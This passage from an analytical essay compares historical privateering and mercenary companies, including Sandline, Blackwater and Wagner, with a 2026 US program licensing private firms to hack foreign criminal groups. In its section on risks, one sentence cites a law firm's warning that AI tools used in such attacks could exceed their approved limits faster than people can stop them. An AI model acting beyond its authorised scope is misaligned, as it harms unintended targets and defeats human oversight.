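| Executive Outcomes, for Sierra Leone, 1995–97 | Drive back a rebel army | 200 to 300 | About $35 million |
| Sandline, for Papua New Guinea, 1997 | Retake the island of Bougainville | About 70 | $36 million, half in advance |
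| Blackwater, for the US State Department in Iraq | Guard diplomats | About 1,000 | $1,222 per guard per day |
| Wagner, for Russia in Ukraine, 2022–23 | Fight alongside the army | About 50,000 at its peak | 86 billion rubles (about $1 billion) in a year |

### Executive Outcomes and Sandline

Eeben Barlow, a former South African officer, founded Executive Outcomes in 1989 and staffed it largely with veterans of the disbanded units. In 1995 the military government of Sierra Leone hired it to fight the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army that had seized the main diamond fields and was close to the capital, Freetown. The company had helicopters and worked with the national army and local militias. It drove the rebels back from the capital within weeks and then retook the diamond fields. A mining company linked to Executive Outcomes received diamond concessions in the same period, and critics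 regarded these as part of the payment.

Sierra Leone held elections early in 1996. The peace agreement that November required the company to leave, which it did in January 1997. In May the country's own soldiers overthrew the elected president and invited the rebels to join them in power.

Supporters of military companies often cite this case, with some justification, because a few hundred men did in months what the national army had failed to do in four years. But the coup showed that the contract had done little to strengthen the government that paid for it. The company's departure may not have caused the coup, since the threat came from the army rather than the rebels the company had been hired to fight. Still, the government had not gained a loyal army, and it lost the company's protection when the contract ended.

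In January 1997 the government of Papua New Guinea hired Sandline, a company run by the retired British officer Tim Spicer, to help defeat separatists on Bougainville and reopen a large copper mine there. Sandline brought in men from Executive Outcomes. In March, before the contractors had begun fighting, the commander of the country's army, Jerry Singirok, had them detained and demanded that the prime minister, Julius Chan, resign. Crowds supported the soldiers, Chan stood aside, and nearly all the contractors left the country.

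Sandline then claimed the second half of its fee. International arbitrators ruled in its favor in 1998, and the government settled for about $13 million. Including the $18 million it had paid in advance, Papua New Guinea spent about $31 million on a military operation the company never carried out. The government argued that its constitution made the agreement illegal, but the arbitrators treated it as an ordinary contract binding on the state. The state therefore remained bound after changing its policy, whereas in 1812 the American president could cancel a privateer's commission at will.

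### Blackwater and Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater fired on civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. They killed seventeen Iraqis and wounded twenty. Heather Penatzer writes in an essay for Compact that the guards thought a car that failed to stop was a car bomb, and that the shooting ended only when one guard drew his weapon on another.

Feldman reports that Blackwater's men fired their weapons on 195 occasions between 2005 and 2007. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that they fired first in more than four-fifths of these incidents. The company's task was defensive, but guards who must protect a convoy above all else have a strong incentive to shoot early.

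Prosecutors then had trouble finding a law that covered the guards. Military courts ordinarily could not try them because they were civilians. An order by the American-led occupation authority had exempted contractors from Iraqi law. A US statute allowed civilian courts to try contractors who supported the Defense Department abroad, but Blackwater worked for the State Department. Prosecutors had to argue that guarding diplomats supported the military's mission, and an appeals court eventually agreed.

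The case took seven years to reach a jury. A judge dismissed the first indictment in 2009 because prosecutors had relied on statements the guards had been compelled to give government investigators. An appeals court revived the case in 2011. In 2014 a jury convicted one guard of murder and three of manslaughter. After an appeal, another jury convicted the first guard of murder again. President Donald Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

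Iraq acted faster, ending contractors' immunity from Iraqi law through an agreement with the United States that took effect in January 2009. It also refused Blackwater a license to operate, and the company lost its main security contract in Iraq that year. As with privateers, withdrawing permission was quicker than proving a crime. However, Iraqi families could not claim against a bond like the one an American privateer's owners had to post.

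Responsibility was also hard to trace through layers of subcontractors. Four Blackwater employees died in an ambush in Fallujah in March 2004, and their deaths helped draw the United States into an assault on the city. Penatzer notes that a congressional committee needed years to establish who had hired the men.

### Wagner and the Russian state

Wagner first appeared in 2014 in the war in eastern Ukraine. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, held large state catering contracts. Russian law did not permit private military companies, and the government long denied any connection with Wagner, which made it useful for operations that Moscow did not want to acknowledge. RFE/RL's *Russia Hoped Africa Corps Would Replicate Wagner's Success. It’s Not Going Well* describes how Wagner's business spread to nearly a dozen countries in Africa and the Middle East. In the Central African Republic, it mined gold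 and diamonds, exported timber and terrorized civilians with the government's approval.

Wagner grew much larger after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as Prigozhin recruited tens of thousands of prisoners. His men captured the city of Bakhmut alongside regular troops after months of fighting. The state paid their wages and supplied their weapons, as Putin later acknowledged, but it did not fully control them. Prigozhin commanded the force, had his own income in Africa, and publicly accused the defense minister of withholding ammunition from his men.

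On 10 June 2023 the defense ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused. On the night of 23 June his men crossed from Ukraine and took over the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column drove to within about 200 kilometers of Moscow. He called off the advance the next day under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

The order made Prigozhin's dispute with the ministry urgent. By signing, he would have lost his command, and he had no comparable position to go to. Jamaica's governor had faced a similar danger in 1716, when he recalled privateers who expected to be prosecuted if they came home. Prigozhin had been quarrelling with the ministry for months, however, so the order may have affected only the timing of the break.

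Putin then let Wagner's fighters choose between signing with the ministry, going home and moving to Belarus. Canning had ended the White Mutiny in India with a similar offer, but the Company's soldiers had not marched on the capital, and nobody killed their leaders afterward. Two months after Wagner's mutiny, Prigozhin died when his plane exploded. Western intelligence agencies believe he was assassinated, according to RFE/RL.

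The state dismantled Wagner and moved parts of it into other forces. In Africa, the defense ministry took over much of its business through a new organization, Africa Corps. This absorption was slow. Wagner did not hand over its operations in Mali until June 2025, two years after the mutiny, according to RFI's *Mali Remains Strategic for Russia Despite Heavy Losses, Investigator Says*.

### Africa Corps in Mali

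Mali's military rulers invited Wagner in late 2021, as French forces prepared to leave. In November 2023 Wagner helped the junta capture Kidal, a stronghold of Tuareg separatists in the north. The following July, separatists and fighters linked to al-Qaeda ambushed a column near the Algerian border and killed 70 Russians. Wagner's successor, Africa Corps, suffered a more public defeat. On 25 April 2026 the same two groups attacked across the country and killed the defense minister, Sadio Camara. *Rebels jeered Putin’s troops out of a key African town* (Princewill, 2026) reports that Africa Corps was nearly surrounded in Kidal and negotiated safe passage out of the town.

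Ulf Laessing, an analyst based in Mali, told RFE/RL that the attackers had probably counted on the Russians not fighting to the end, because "They're mercenaries." Machiavelli made the same complaint about hired soldiers five centuries ago. But by then these men belonged to a unit of the Russian defense ministry, so their conduct tells us little about private companies. A regular garrison, outnumbered and far from help, might have negotiated too. Africa Corps said it had left by joint decision with Mali's government.

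The fighting then turned partly in Russia's favor. The unit has about 2,500 men in Mali, according to Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, or about 2,000, according to Africanews' *Mali : près de 350 combattants russes tués en trois ans* (2026). The Conflict Insights Group, an American research organization cited by Reuters, found that after April recorded air strikes in Mali rose from just under seven a week to nearly 16, and weekly deaths from the strikes rose from just under 25 to more than 60. Malian and Russian troops retook Kidal on 6 October. The separatists said they had withdrawn without direct fighting because of Russian air power, according to allAfrica's *Mali Army Retakes Kidal With Russian Support* (2026).

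Leaked records from Russia's statistics agency list 349 Russian fighters killed in Mali between September 2023 and September 2026. An investigator told RFI that this was more than 10 percent of the force. Because fighters rotated in and out, the share of everyone who served there must be lower. Moscow did not publish the losses under either Wagner or Africa Corps.

The takeover gave Russia clearer control over the force and removed a rival commander, but it does not seem to have made the force more restrained. Civilian deaths have risen, and the Conflict Insights Group expects this to help the insurgents recruit. The Russian state also seems to have taken over Wagner's business model as well as its men. Africa Corps now escorts fuel convoys to the capital, and a report cited in allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026) says Mali pays for this through mining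 concessions and gold-refining deals.

### Who counts as a mercenary

The main international definition dates from 1977, before most of these companies existed. Article 47 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions says that a mercenary has no right to be treated as a combatant or a prisoner of war. A person must meet all six of its tests:

1. Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict.
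2. He takes a direct part in the hostilities.
3. He fights essentially for private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him substantially more than it pays its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
4. He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls.
5. He does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
6. No outside state has sent him on official duty as a member of its own armed forces.

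Failing any one test is enough to escape the definition, and all five of the forces below had at least one way out of the article:

| Force | Obstacle to applying Article 47 |
|---|---|
| Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone | The protocol covers wars between states, and this was a civil war |
| Sandline on Bougainville | Also an internal conflict, and the contract made its men special constables |
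| American Blackwater guards in Iraq | Their own country was a party to the war, and their job was to guard, not to fight |
| Russian members of Wagner in Ukraine | Their own country was a party to the war |
| Africa Corps in Mali | Also an internal conflict, and a state sent its members as part of its own forces |

The third test is also hard to apply, because a prosecutor or captor would have to prove why a person fought. The article only removes protections that a lawful combatant would have, and does not make being a mercenary a crime.

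The UN convention of 1989 goes further by making it an offense to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. Its definition covers civil wars and does not require that a person has fought, though a mercenary himself commits an offense only if he takes a direct part in hostilities or violence. A second definition covers foreigners recruited to overthrow a government. But the convention keeps the tests of motive and nationality, and fewer than a quarter of the UN's members have joined. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France are not among them. Penatzer cites a UN report that treated Blackwater's work as military activity forbidden by the convention. That is doubtful even leaving aside that the United States has not joined, because most of the guards at Nisour Square were Americans in a war their country was fighting.

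South Africa tried to control the companies through domestic law. Its Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 banned mercenary activity, defined as fighting for private gain, and required government approval for other military services abroad, such as training and logistics. Executive Outcomes closed within months. Like the old neutrality laws, the act applied to what citizens did in other states' wars, but it also regulated companies' contracts.

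The law did not stop the business, as later South African firms show. STTEP, chaired by the founder of Executive Outcomes, fought in Nigeria in 2015. From 2019, the Dyck Advisory Group trained officers and fought insurgents for the Mozambican police. According to Brailey, its contract ended amid reports that it had used violence against civilians. A government can close a company more easily than it can control the former employees, who can form a new firm or work for one abroad.

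### The Montreux Document and the industry code

Seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and South Africa, agreed on the Montreux Document in September 2008, a year after the Nisour Square shootings. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had led the talks. The document restates the existing legal duties of states that hire private military companies, states where the companies operate and states where they are based. It also recommends about seventy good practices, such as vetting staff and checking a company's record before hiring it. More than fifty states now support the document, but it creates no new legal obligations and has no body that can punish a state for ignoring it.

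Companies adopted their own code of conduct in 2010. It limits the use of force mainly to self-defense and the defense of others, and requires firms to vet and train their staff. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) has overseen the code since 2013. Governments, companies and civil society groups share control of its board. By April 2026 the association had 189 companies and ten member governments, up from three in 2017. More than half of the companies had full certification.

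The code has force mainly because clients demand it. ICoCA told its board that its growth came largely from tender rules, especially in Iraq and Somalia, and that Swiss embassies require certification in their contracts. In Uganda, the oil company TotalEnergies requires every security firm on a pipeline project to be a member. A company that loses its certification may lose business, much as a privateer's captain lost his income when a government withdrew his commission. But most privateers needed a commission to operate at all, while a security company can look for a client who does not ask about the code.

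The evidence that members comply is weak. ICoCA told a meeting that it had recently recertified 17 companies in ten countries and that it rarely found significant problems when recertifying. But this is ICoCA's own account, and it covers companies that chose to join and had already been certified once. At the same meeting, ICoCA said it needed stronger oversight of certified firms that subcontract to smaller ones. Subcontracting had obscured who hired the men killed in Fallujah. Companies such as Wagner, which governments hired for unrestricted violence, had little reason to join.

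### The UN talks

States have discussed a stronger international instrument for more than fifteen years. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group whose mandate expressly included the option of a legally binding agreement (UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental working group*). The group that replaced it in 2017 has a more cautious mandate, to work out the content of a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof" (UN Human Rights Council (2022)). This leaves open whether the framework will be legally binding.

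The new group has made slow progress. In April 2025 it discussed a revised fourth draft (ICoCA 2025), and at its seventh session a year later it had a revised fifth draft but still no agreed text. According to Privacy International's *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, surveillance was not a major part of the companies' services in 2017, but they now increasingly sell surveillance, data collection and cyber operations. The campaign group wants the draft to treat these activities as it treats weapons. The draft's rules on weapons also have gaps, according to a working paper described in Geneva Academy's *New working paper identifies regulatory gaps in UN draft instrument*.

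### Whether the norm has collapsed

Many critics say the return of military companies shows that the norm against mercenaries that Percy described has collapsed. Penatzer argues that the United States has weakened itself by selling off its monopoly on violence. Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, is again in favor with the American government. One of his new companies has a contract worth $10 million a year to fight criminal networks that threaten Peru's gold mines, and he has also worked against gangs in Haiti.

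Defenders of Percy's view can reply that most companies avoid offensive combat and seek a state's approval. Executive Outcomes and Sandline sold offensive combat, and both closed. The firms that prospered in Iraq sold protection and called themselves security companies. Their choice of work and language suggests that open mercenary service still carried a stigma, at least in Western countries, where clients and regulators could punish a company for it.

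The claim that private military companies stay out of offensive combat has become harder to defend. Wagner attacked Bakhmut, and governments hired STTEP and the Dyck Advisory Group to fight insurgents. Guarding and fighting also proved hard to separate in Baghdad, where employees of a company hired to provide protection killed seventeen people. However, the thousands of contractors who work as unarmed truck drivers and cooks are poor evidence that states no longer object to mercenaries.

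The stronger part of the reply is that these companies had state approval, since almost every one of them worked for a government. A group of private investors that tried to act alone failed. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British officer, and about seventy others planned to overthrow the ruler of Equatorial Guinea, which has large oil reserves. Police arrested them at Harare airport in Zimbabwe before they left. Mann later received a 34-year sentence in Equatorial Guinea.

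Feldman argues that only public bodies may decide to use military force, but that a state may hire contractors for the ranks if it regulates them properly. In his view, contractors may not command, because a commander must be able to punish his men, including by imprisonment, and only public officials should have that power. Mann's group lacked the public authorization that Feldman requires. Prigozhin violated the rule on command, because he led an army under his own discipline while the state paid for it.

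On this evidence, the objection to using force without a state's permission is still strong, but the objection to fighting for pay has weakened. European governments had made much the same distinction when they kept Gurkhas and the Foreign Legion. They put those soldiers under their own officers, however, whereas several governments since the Cold War have hired officers as well as soldiers.

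## The return of licensed private force in cyberspace, 2025 to 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a program under which private American companies would break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. CNN called the companies "cyber privateers". Like privateers, they would need the government's permission and might have to post a bond, but nobody has promised them a share of what they seize. Several bills in Congress would revive the letter of marque, though none seems to have left committee.

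### The memorandum of August 2026

American companies could defend their own networks, but the law barred them from "hacking back", or counterattacking hackers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). The Trump administration spent months preparing to change this. In December 2025, Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described a draft strategy to enlist companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. The final strategy of March 2026 called on the country to "unleash the private sector", according to Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that contractors were already bidding for the work that spring but were unsure where defense ended and offense began.

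The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) covers two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system without its owner's permission to collect information, which may help in planning a later attack. In an effects operation, the company manipulates, disrupts or destroys the target's systems or data.

A company may propose an operation, but it cannot act until the program's two directors have reviewed the plan and approved it in writing. The attorney general appoints one director and the secretary of homeland security appoints the other. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum's public text gives nobody else the power to approve such an operation, but the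 memorandum also has a classified annex.

To join, a company needs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The directors set minimum standards for its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, the security of its premises and the vetting of its staff, and they reassess the company at least once a year. The standards must leave room for small specialist firms as well as large ones, but requiring a record may make this harder, because few companies could lawfully have acquired one except by working for the government.

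The permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the US government, Americans or American interests. The memorandum excludes a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Officials must assume that a group has no such tie unless "clear intelligence" establishes one. A company could therefore attack a gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service but otherwise robs people on its own account, because that gang is not wholly under the service's direction. This makes the exclusion narrower than Hardy (2026) suggests in *Missed the Marque*, which criticizes the program for leaving out the state-linked hackers who do the most damage.

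The two departments may, but need not, require a company to keep at least $1 million in a bond or escrow account, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that goes beyond what the directors approved, for example by hitting an American's computer, must stop, limit the effects on that person's data and notify the program immediately.

The memorandum's public text does not shield companies from lawsuits or prosecution. It relies on an exception for authorized law enforcement and intelligence work in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Hardy reports that no court has decided whether the exception covers a private company acting for the government. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a company that lost a lawsuit could not use it to recover the damages from the government.

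The directors had sixty days, until 11 October 2026, to write the operating procedures, and 180 days, until 8 February 2027, to submit their first report. In mid-October the administration was still working to fill the program's leadership posts and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). By December there was no clear public sign that a company had carried out an operation, though one could have done so in secret because part of the procedure is classified.

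### How it compares with a privateer's commission

The American rules of 1812 are the closest historical comparison, because they also combined a license with detailed conditions:

| Feature | Privateer's commission, 1812 | Cyber program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Act of Congress | Presidential memorandum, under law enforcement powers |
| Targets | Ships of a declared enemy | Foreign criminal groups not wholly run by a government |
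| Approval | One commission for many captures | Written approval of each operation |
| Vetting | Statement of owners, ship, guns and crew | Technical record, secure premises, staff checks |
| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000, always | At least $1 million, if the contract requires it |
| Reward | Proceeds of captures | No terms in the public text |
| Records | Sworn journal | Reports to the program |
| Review afterward | Prize court | The program's own officials |
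| Claims by injured parties | Damages from the owners, commander and ship | No provision |

In an essay for Aspen Digital, former cyber policy official Devin Lynch treats the bond as the best evidence that the program is privateering under another name, because governments command their own agents but take bonds from people they license. An ordinary contractor's bond guarantees that the government gets the work it paid for, whereas this one punishes misconduct in the use of force, as privateers' bonds did.

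He is probably right about the bond's purpose, but it is a weak safeguard. It is optional, and Hardy points out that the memorandum does not define what non-compliance would forfeit it. Losing a million dollars might ruin a small security firm but would hardly matter to a large technology company. By comparison, a $5,000 bond in 1812 was about a fifth of the cost of fitting out a typical privateer.

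Government approval is much stricter than it was in 1812, when a captain could choose which enemy ships to chase. Lynch accepts this but argues that approving an operation at the start does not amount to supervising it. An operation can spread through a network faster than any official can follow. The memorandum also relies on the company to notice that it has hit the wrong target or is about to cause a death.

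The companies would still be private by the standard of the 1907 Hague rules on converting merchant ships into warships, because the government controls them mainly through a contract, not military discipline. The rules themselves do not apply to hacking.

Denying companies a share of the money they seize removes one of the worst incentives in privateering, because they have less reason to prefer rich gangs to dangerous ones. However, the memorandum lets companies make commercial agreements with private businesses, which can give them information about threats. A company could then propose operations against hackers who attack its customers. It must disclose these agreements, and the directors still decide, but customers would have some influence over where the government used force.

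Without a prize court, people the companies harm by mistake have no obvious place to complain. These would include the owners of a foreign business whose server a company wrongly disables.

Lynch accuses the administration of going around Congress, which holds the constitutional power to grant letters of marque. The administration says the companies are contractors assisting federal law enforcement and need no such letter. This is reasonable if officials really direct the work, but the constitutional objection would be much stronger if the companies chose the targets and officials merely signed the forms.

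### The letter-of-marque bills

The United States never signed the Declaration of Paris, and three sets of bills would let the President issue letters of marque again:

| Bill | Introduced | Targets | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam-farm bill, H.R. 4988 | August 2025 | People and property of cybercriminals abroad, including foreign governments | House Foreign Affairs |
| Cartel bill, S. 3567 (House version, H.R. 1238) | December 2025 in the Senate | People and property of drug cartels abroad | Senate Foreign Relations |
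| Cyber bill, S. 5000 and H.R. 9697 | July 2026 | Assets and infrastructure abroad of hackers on a public list | Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs |

Representative David Schweikert introduced the first of these, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*. He argued in his office's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025) that criminal syndicates backed by foreign governments are robbing older Americans and that existing tools cannot keep up. His bill would let private parties use "all means reasonably necessary" to seize people and property abroad. It counts a foreign government as a possible criminal enterprise, so a license holder could seize the property of a country at peace with the United States. The bill also lacks the medieval rule that a license holder could take only as much as he had lost.

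Senator Mike Lee's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* uses nearly the same wording for cartels. Both bills require a bond and let the President set the amount.

Lee's later *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* is closer to the rules of 1812. License holders would post a bond, keep a log of their activities and seizures for at least five years, and avoid knowingly attacking Americans. They could use malware against the foreign hackers on the President's list. The list may include the sponsors of an attack as well as those who carried it out.

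*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from Senator Mike Lee's office, quotes him describing the plan as "splitting the profits with the federal government". His bill is less clear about the split. If a company recovers $10 million in stolen cryptocurrency, the President may take up to 15 percent, or $1.5 million, to fund bounties for license holders. The other $8.5 million might belong to the company or to the theft victims, since the bill is also meant to return stolen money to them. Under another clause, recovered funds not spent on bounties or informers' rewards go to a general fund for crime victims. The bill creates no prize court to decide who gets the money.

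The bill would also bar lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorized, which is more protection than American privateers had. If Congress authorized traditional letters, as the cartel bill would, the President could let holders of cyber letters operate on land and at sea too.

None of these proposals looks close to becoming law. Lee's cyber bill had no cosponsors in early September 2026, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk, and Schweikert's bill had spent more than a year in committee.

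### Whether the government needs the companies

The best argument for the program is that the government cannot pursue most of these criminals itself. According to Hardy, the analyst Tom Uren says the FBI can go after only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities. Private companies could plausibly do some of the remaining work. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, but that figure is not evidence that attacking the criminals' computers would reduce the losses.

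Lynch prefers methods that already exist. Police forces in several countries took down the criminal groups Emotet, Hive and LockBit with warrants and help from private experts, and Microsoft uses civil lawsuits against networks of hijacked computers. These cases show that companies can contribute without carrying out attacks of their own. Governments may not be able to run such operations often enough, however, and Lynch himself wants the United States to expand its public cyber forces. He and Uren disagree mostly about whether to use private attackers until that expansion happens.

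Mistaken attribution is the most immediate danger. Hackers often work through other people's computers, and Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* calls the methods for identifying hackers underdeveloped. Advance approval helps only if the evidence is good, and much of it may come from the company that wants to carry out the operation. Automation could make errors worse. The memorandum encourages the program to automate its work where appropriate, and the law firm Crowell's *License to Hack* warns that AI tools used in the attacks could exceed their approved limits faster than people can stop them.

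American approval also cannot make an intrusion legal in the country where the hacked computer is. A company's employees might face prosecution there, as Confederate privateers did in Union courts, or arrest in another country that agreed to extradite them. They may not be much safer at home. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) questions whether the companies could claim the government's immunity.

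Retaliation is another risk. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*, participants could become targets themselves, and foreign governments that work with criminals might step up their own attacks. This is the old problem of entanglement, and the presumption that gangs are independent makes it more likely, because a government that shelters a gang may not care that American officials classified the gang as private.

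China revised its law on mobilizing civilian resources for defense sixteen days after Trump signed the memorandum, and Fair Observer presents the revision as a similar move. The timing is poor evidence of retaliation, because governments rarely rewrite such a law in two weeks.

The program may also attract the wrong companies. Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at firms large enough to make a difference will accept such poorly defined risks, and Hardy sees no financial reason for them to. A shortage of volunteers would limit both the good and the harm the program could do. But the companies that did volunteer might be those with the least to lose from a mistake, and a $1 million bond would do little to compensate the people they injured.

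If too few companies volunteer, the administration may have to loosen its terms, as Henry VIII did for privateers in 1544. It will be under pressure to offer companies protection from lawsuits and a share of recovered money, and Lee's bill already points toward both.

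## Why states withdrew the licences

If the American government offers private hackers better terms, it will revive a bargain that most governments had abandoned by 1900. Scholars disagree about why they did. Thomson's explanation, that states began to hold one another responsible for violence launched from their territory, is the best supported. It explains why governments wanted to control private force, but it explains less well when they acted and whether they took that force over.

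### The accountability theory

In Thomson's account, rulers licensed violence to gain wealth and power cheaply, and to avoid blame when other rulers complained.

But licence holders had their own interests. In 1621 the shah of Persia asked the English East India Company to help him take Hormuz from the Portuguese. The company demanded half the plunder and half the customs duties, and the joint force captured Hormuz in 1622, although England and Portugal were at peace. The English government had to decide whether this was piracy. The company paid the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each, and then received control of the Persian trade.

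Companies could also defy their own governments. In 1644 the directors of the Dutch East India Company told the Dutch parliament that the forts the company had captured were private property, which they could sell even to the king of Spain, the country's enemy. In 1741 men at a Hudson's Bay Company fort fired across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter there.

Some rulers harmed by such violence refused to accept that it was private. In the 1690s pirates based on Madagascar, most of them English speakers, robbed ships belonging to the Mughal emperor of India. The emperor accused the English East India Company of working with them. After the pirates captured one ship, he seized company property, imprisoned fifty employees and declared that he would hold Europeans who traded with India responsible for the safety of his ships. The company asked London for naval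 help and for permission to prosecute the pirates. London refused both, so the company escorted the emperor's ships itself, and the pirates began to attack its vessels too. In 1699 the government sent four warships to Madagascar, and their commander offered the pirates an amnesty. By the middle of 1701 the pirate community had almost disappeared.

After a British privateer attacked a Prussian ship, Frederick the Great also made Britain pay by seizing money that English investors had lent him and using the interest to compensate the affected merchants.

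Thomson concludes from such cases that the pressure to end private violence came from other rulers. The public often resisted, as when American juries acquitted privateers and filibusters. Foreign demands helped governments overcome this resistance, because other rulers would recognize a government's authority over a territory only if it controlled the violence that came out of it. A government that claimed the sole right to use force at home could not deny responsibility for what its people did abroad.

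She also argues that nobody planned the result. Governments dealt with one quarrel at a time, so they banned privateering by treaty, restricted mercenaries by domestic law and let the companies go bankrupt, merge or pass to the state. In her view, rulers still wanted wealth and power but had learned how licensing harmed them. She denies that a dominant country dictated the rules, since the United States, then a weak country, set the standard for neutrality laws.

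The claim about learning is hard to accept, because rulers knew what problems licensing caused long before they gave it up. England executed Sir Walter Raleigh in 1618 after Spain protested about his raids. It broke up the pirate base on Madagascar by 1701, then authorized pirates from the island to attack French and Spanish ships in its next war. Something other than rulers' knowledge must have changed before the nineteenth century.

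### Four rival explanations

The rival explanations differ about what changed. Each has implications for when states should act, who should move first and what should become of the private force:

| Explanation | When states should act | Who should move first | What should happen to the private force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | After complaints or threats from other states | Any state that fears a war it did not choose, even a weak one | The state controls its use but may leave it in private hands |
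| State capacity | Once the state can pay for and supervise its own forces | Rich states with strong forces | It loses its business or joins the state's forces |
| A dominant power | When private force threatens that power | The dominant power | Other states give it up, while the dominant power keeps what suits it |
| Moral norms | After opinion turns against it, even at a military cost | Countries where disapproval is strongest | It ends, or continues under another name |
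| Domestic politics | After a defeat, revolution or scandal weakens its supporters | It varies with each country's politics | It depends on who wins, and influential holders do well |

**State capacity.** Tabarrok argues that navies replaced privateers once governments could afford and monitor them. Mabee argues more broadly that pirates and privateers added to the state's power, and that the growth of navies, trade between empires and capitalism later made them less useful. He objects that Thomson applies a modern distinction between state and private business to rulers who treated their realms much like family estates. Governments of the time also believed that a country grew rich by taking trade from its rivals, so plunder was an ordinary part of commerce.

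State capacity would explain why Britain tolerated the problems of privateering for so long. The problems were old, but privateers became less useful once the navy could do their work. Chartered companies are harder to reconcile with this argument. Thomson calls them defunct by 1870, yet Britain chartered the Royal Niger Company in 1886 and the British South Africa Company in 1889, when it was far richer than in 1600. It could have governed these territories itself but preferred to let shareholders pay. Capacity therefore has to include what taxpayers are willing to fund, which makes it harder to measure and easier to adjust to fit the facts.

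Pressure from a dominant power does not easily explain why states withdrew the licences, because Britain, the strongest naval power, struggled to end the raids of the Barbary corsairs. The rulers of Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli licensed these corsairs to attack the ships of countries that had not paid for protection. European states had long found the raids useful, because a country that paid could trade safely while its competitors' ships were exposed to attack. A British admiral proposed a joint fleet against the corsairs at the Congress of Vienna in 1814, but it was never formed. Britain and the Netherlands destroyed the Algerian navy in 1816, but the raids soon resumed. Another plan for a joint fleet failed in 1818 because Britain did not want Russian warships in the Mediterranean.

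France ended Barbary corsairing in 1830 by invading Algiers with 37,000 men after a quarrel over a debt. Britain, the strongest naval power, had helped to prolong the practice and opposed its rival's invasion, but force still decided the outcome. Thomson's claim that power did not settle the rules fits European states, which could bargain with one another, better than it fits North Africa.

**Moral norms.** The Prussian case showed that the old disapproval of mercenaries that Percy describes cannot by itself explain when states acted. The British government's private reasons for helping to abolish privateering were self-interested rather than moral. Palmerston told the queen that Britain would "find it for her Interest" to help, because Britain had the most trade to lose and the largest navy.

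Norms better explain how states have paid for foreign soldiers since then. According to *A Few More Sovereignties*, a short review of Thomson's book, governments now have to disguise such deals. During the Vietnam War the United States covered nearly all the costs of the South Korean, Philippine and Thai troops who fought beside its own, and also paid them allowances. When the terms became known, the Thai press called the arrangement mercenary. In 1980 Pakistan agreed to supply Saudi Arabia with up to 10,000 troops, who would wear Saudi uniforms, as part of a deal that brought Pakistan $1 billion a year in aid. Governments would have less reason to disguise these deals if nobody disapproved of hiring soldiers. However, the disapproval may be a result of the old restrictions rather than their cause.

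Avant uses domestic politics to explain citizen armies, and the explanation also fits some of the companies. James I revoked the Virginia Company's charter in 1624, after the company's reformers had drafted a freer government for the colony than England had and its members had rejected his candidates for treasurer. Spain had no part in this decision, although James's advisers had once worried about what it would say about the colony.

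### The cases side by side

Each period below begins with the first measure that withdrew permission or powers, so it excludes older rules such as bonds. The last two rows cover licences that states still issue.

| Case | Trigger | Method | Years to effective end | Enforcement | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic pirates, including Jamaica's former privateers | Spanish complaints, then attacks on British trade | Prohibition, with pardons | 10 (1716–1726) | Patrols, a new governor, hangings | Wartime privateering |
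| Privateering | A wartime bargain over neutral trade | Prohibition | 11 (1854–1865) | Closed ports, threat of retaliation | Armed merchant ships under naval command |
| Hired foreign regiments | Revolution in France, defeat in Prussia, army reform in Britain | Replacement by citizens, partial absorption | About 80 (1792–1870s) | Each government's own recruiting rules | Gurkhas, French Foreign Legion |
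| Private help in foreign wars | French privateers in American ports | Prohibition, with licensed exceptions | No clear end (from 1794) | Courts, customs officers, claims between states | Volunteers who enlist abroad |
| East India Company armies | Disputes over money and misrule, then rebellion | Absorption | 88 (1773–1861) | Acts of Parliament, discharge for unwilling soldiers | Separate Indian regiments |
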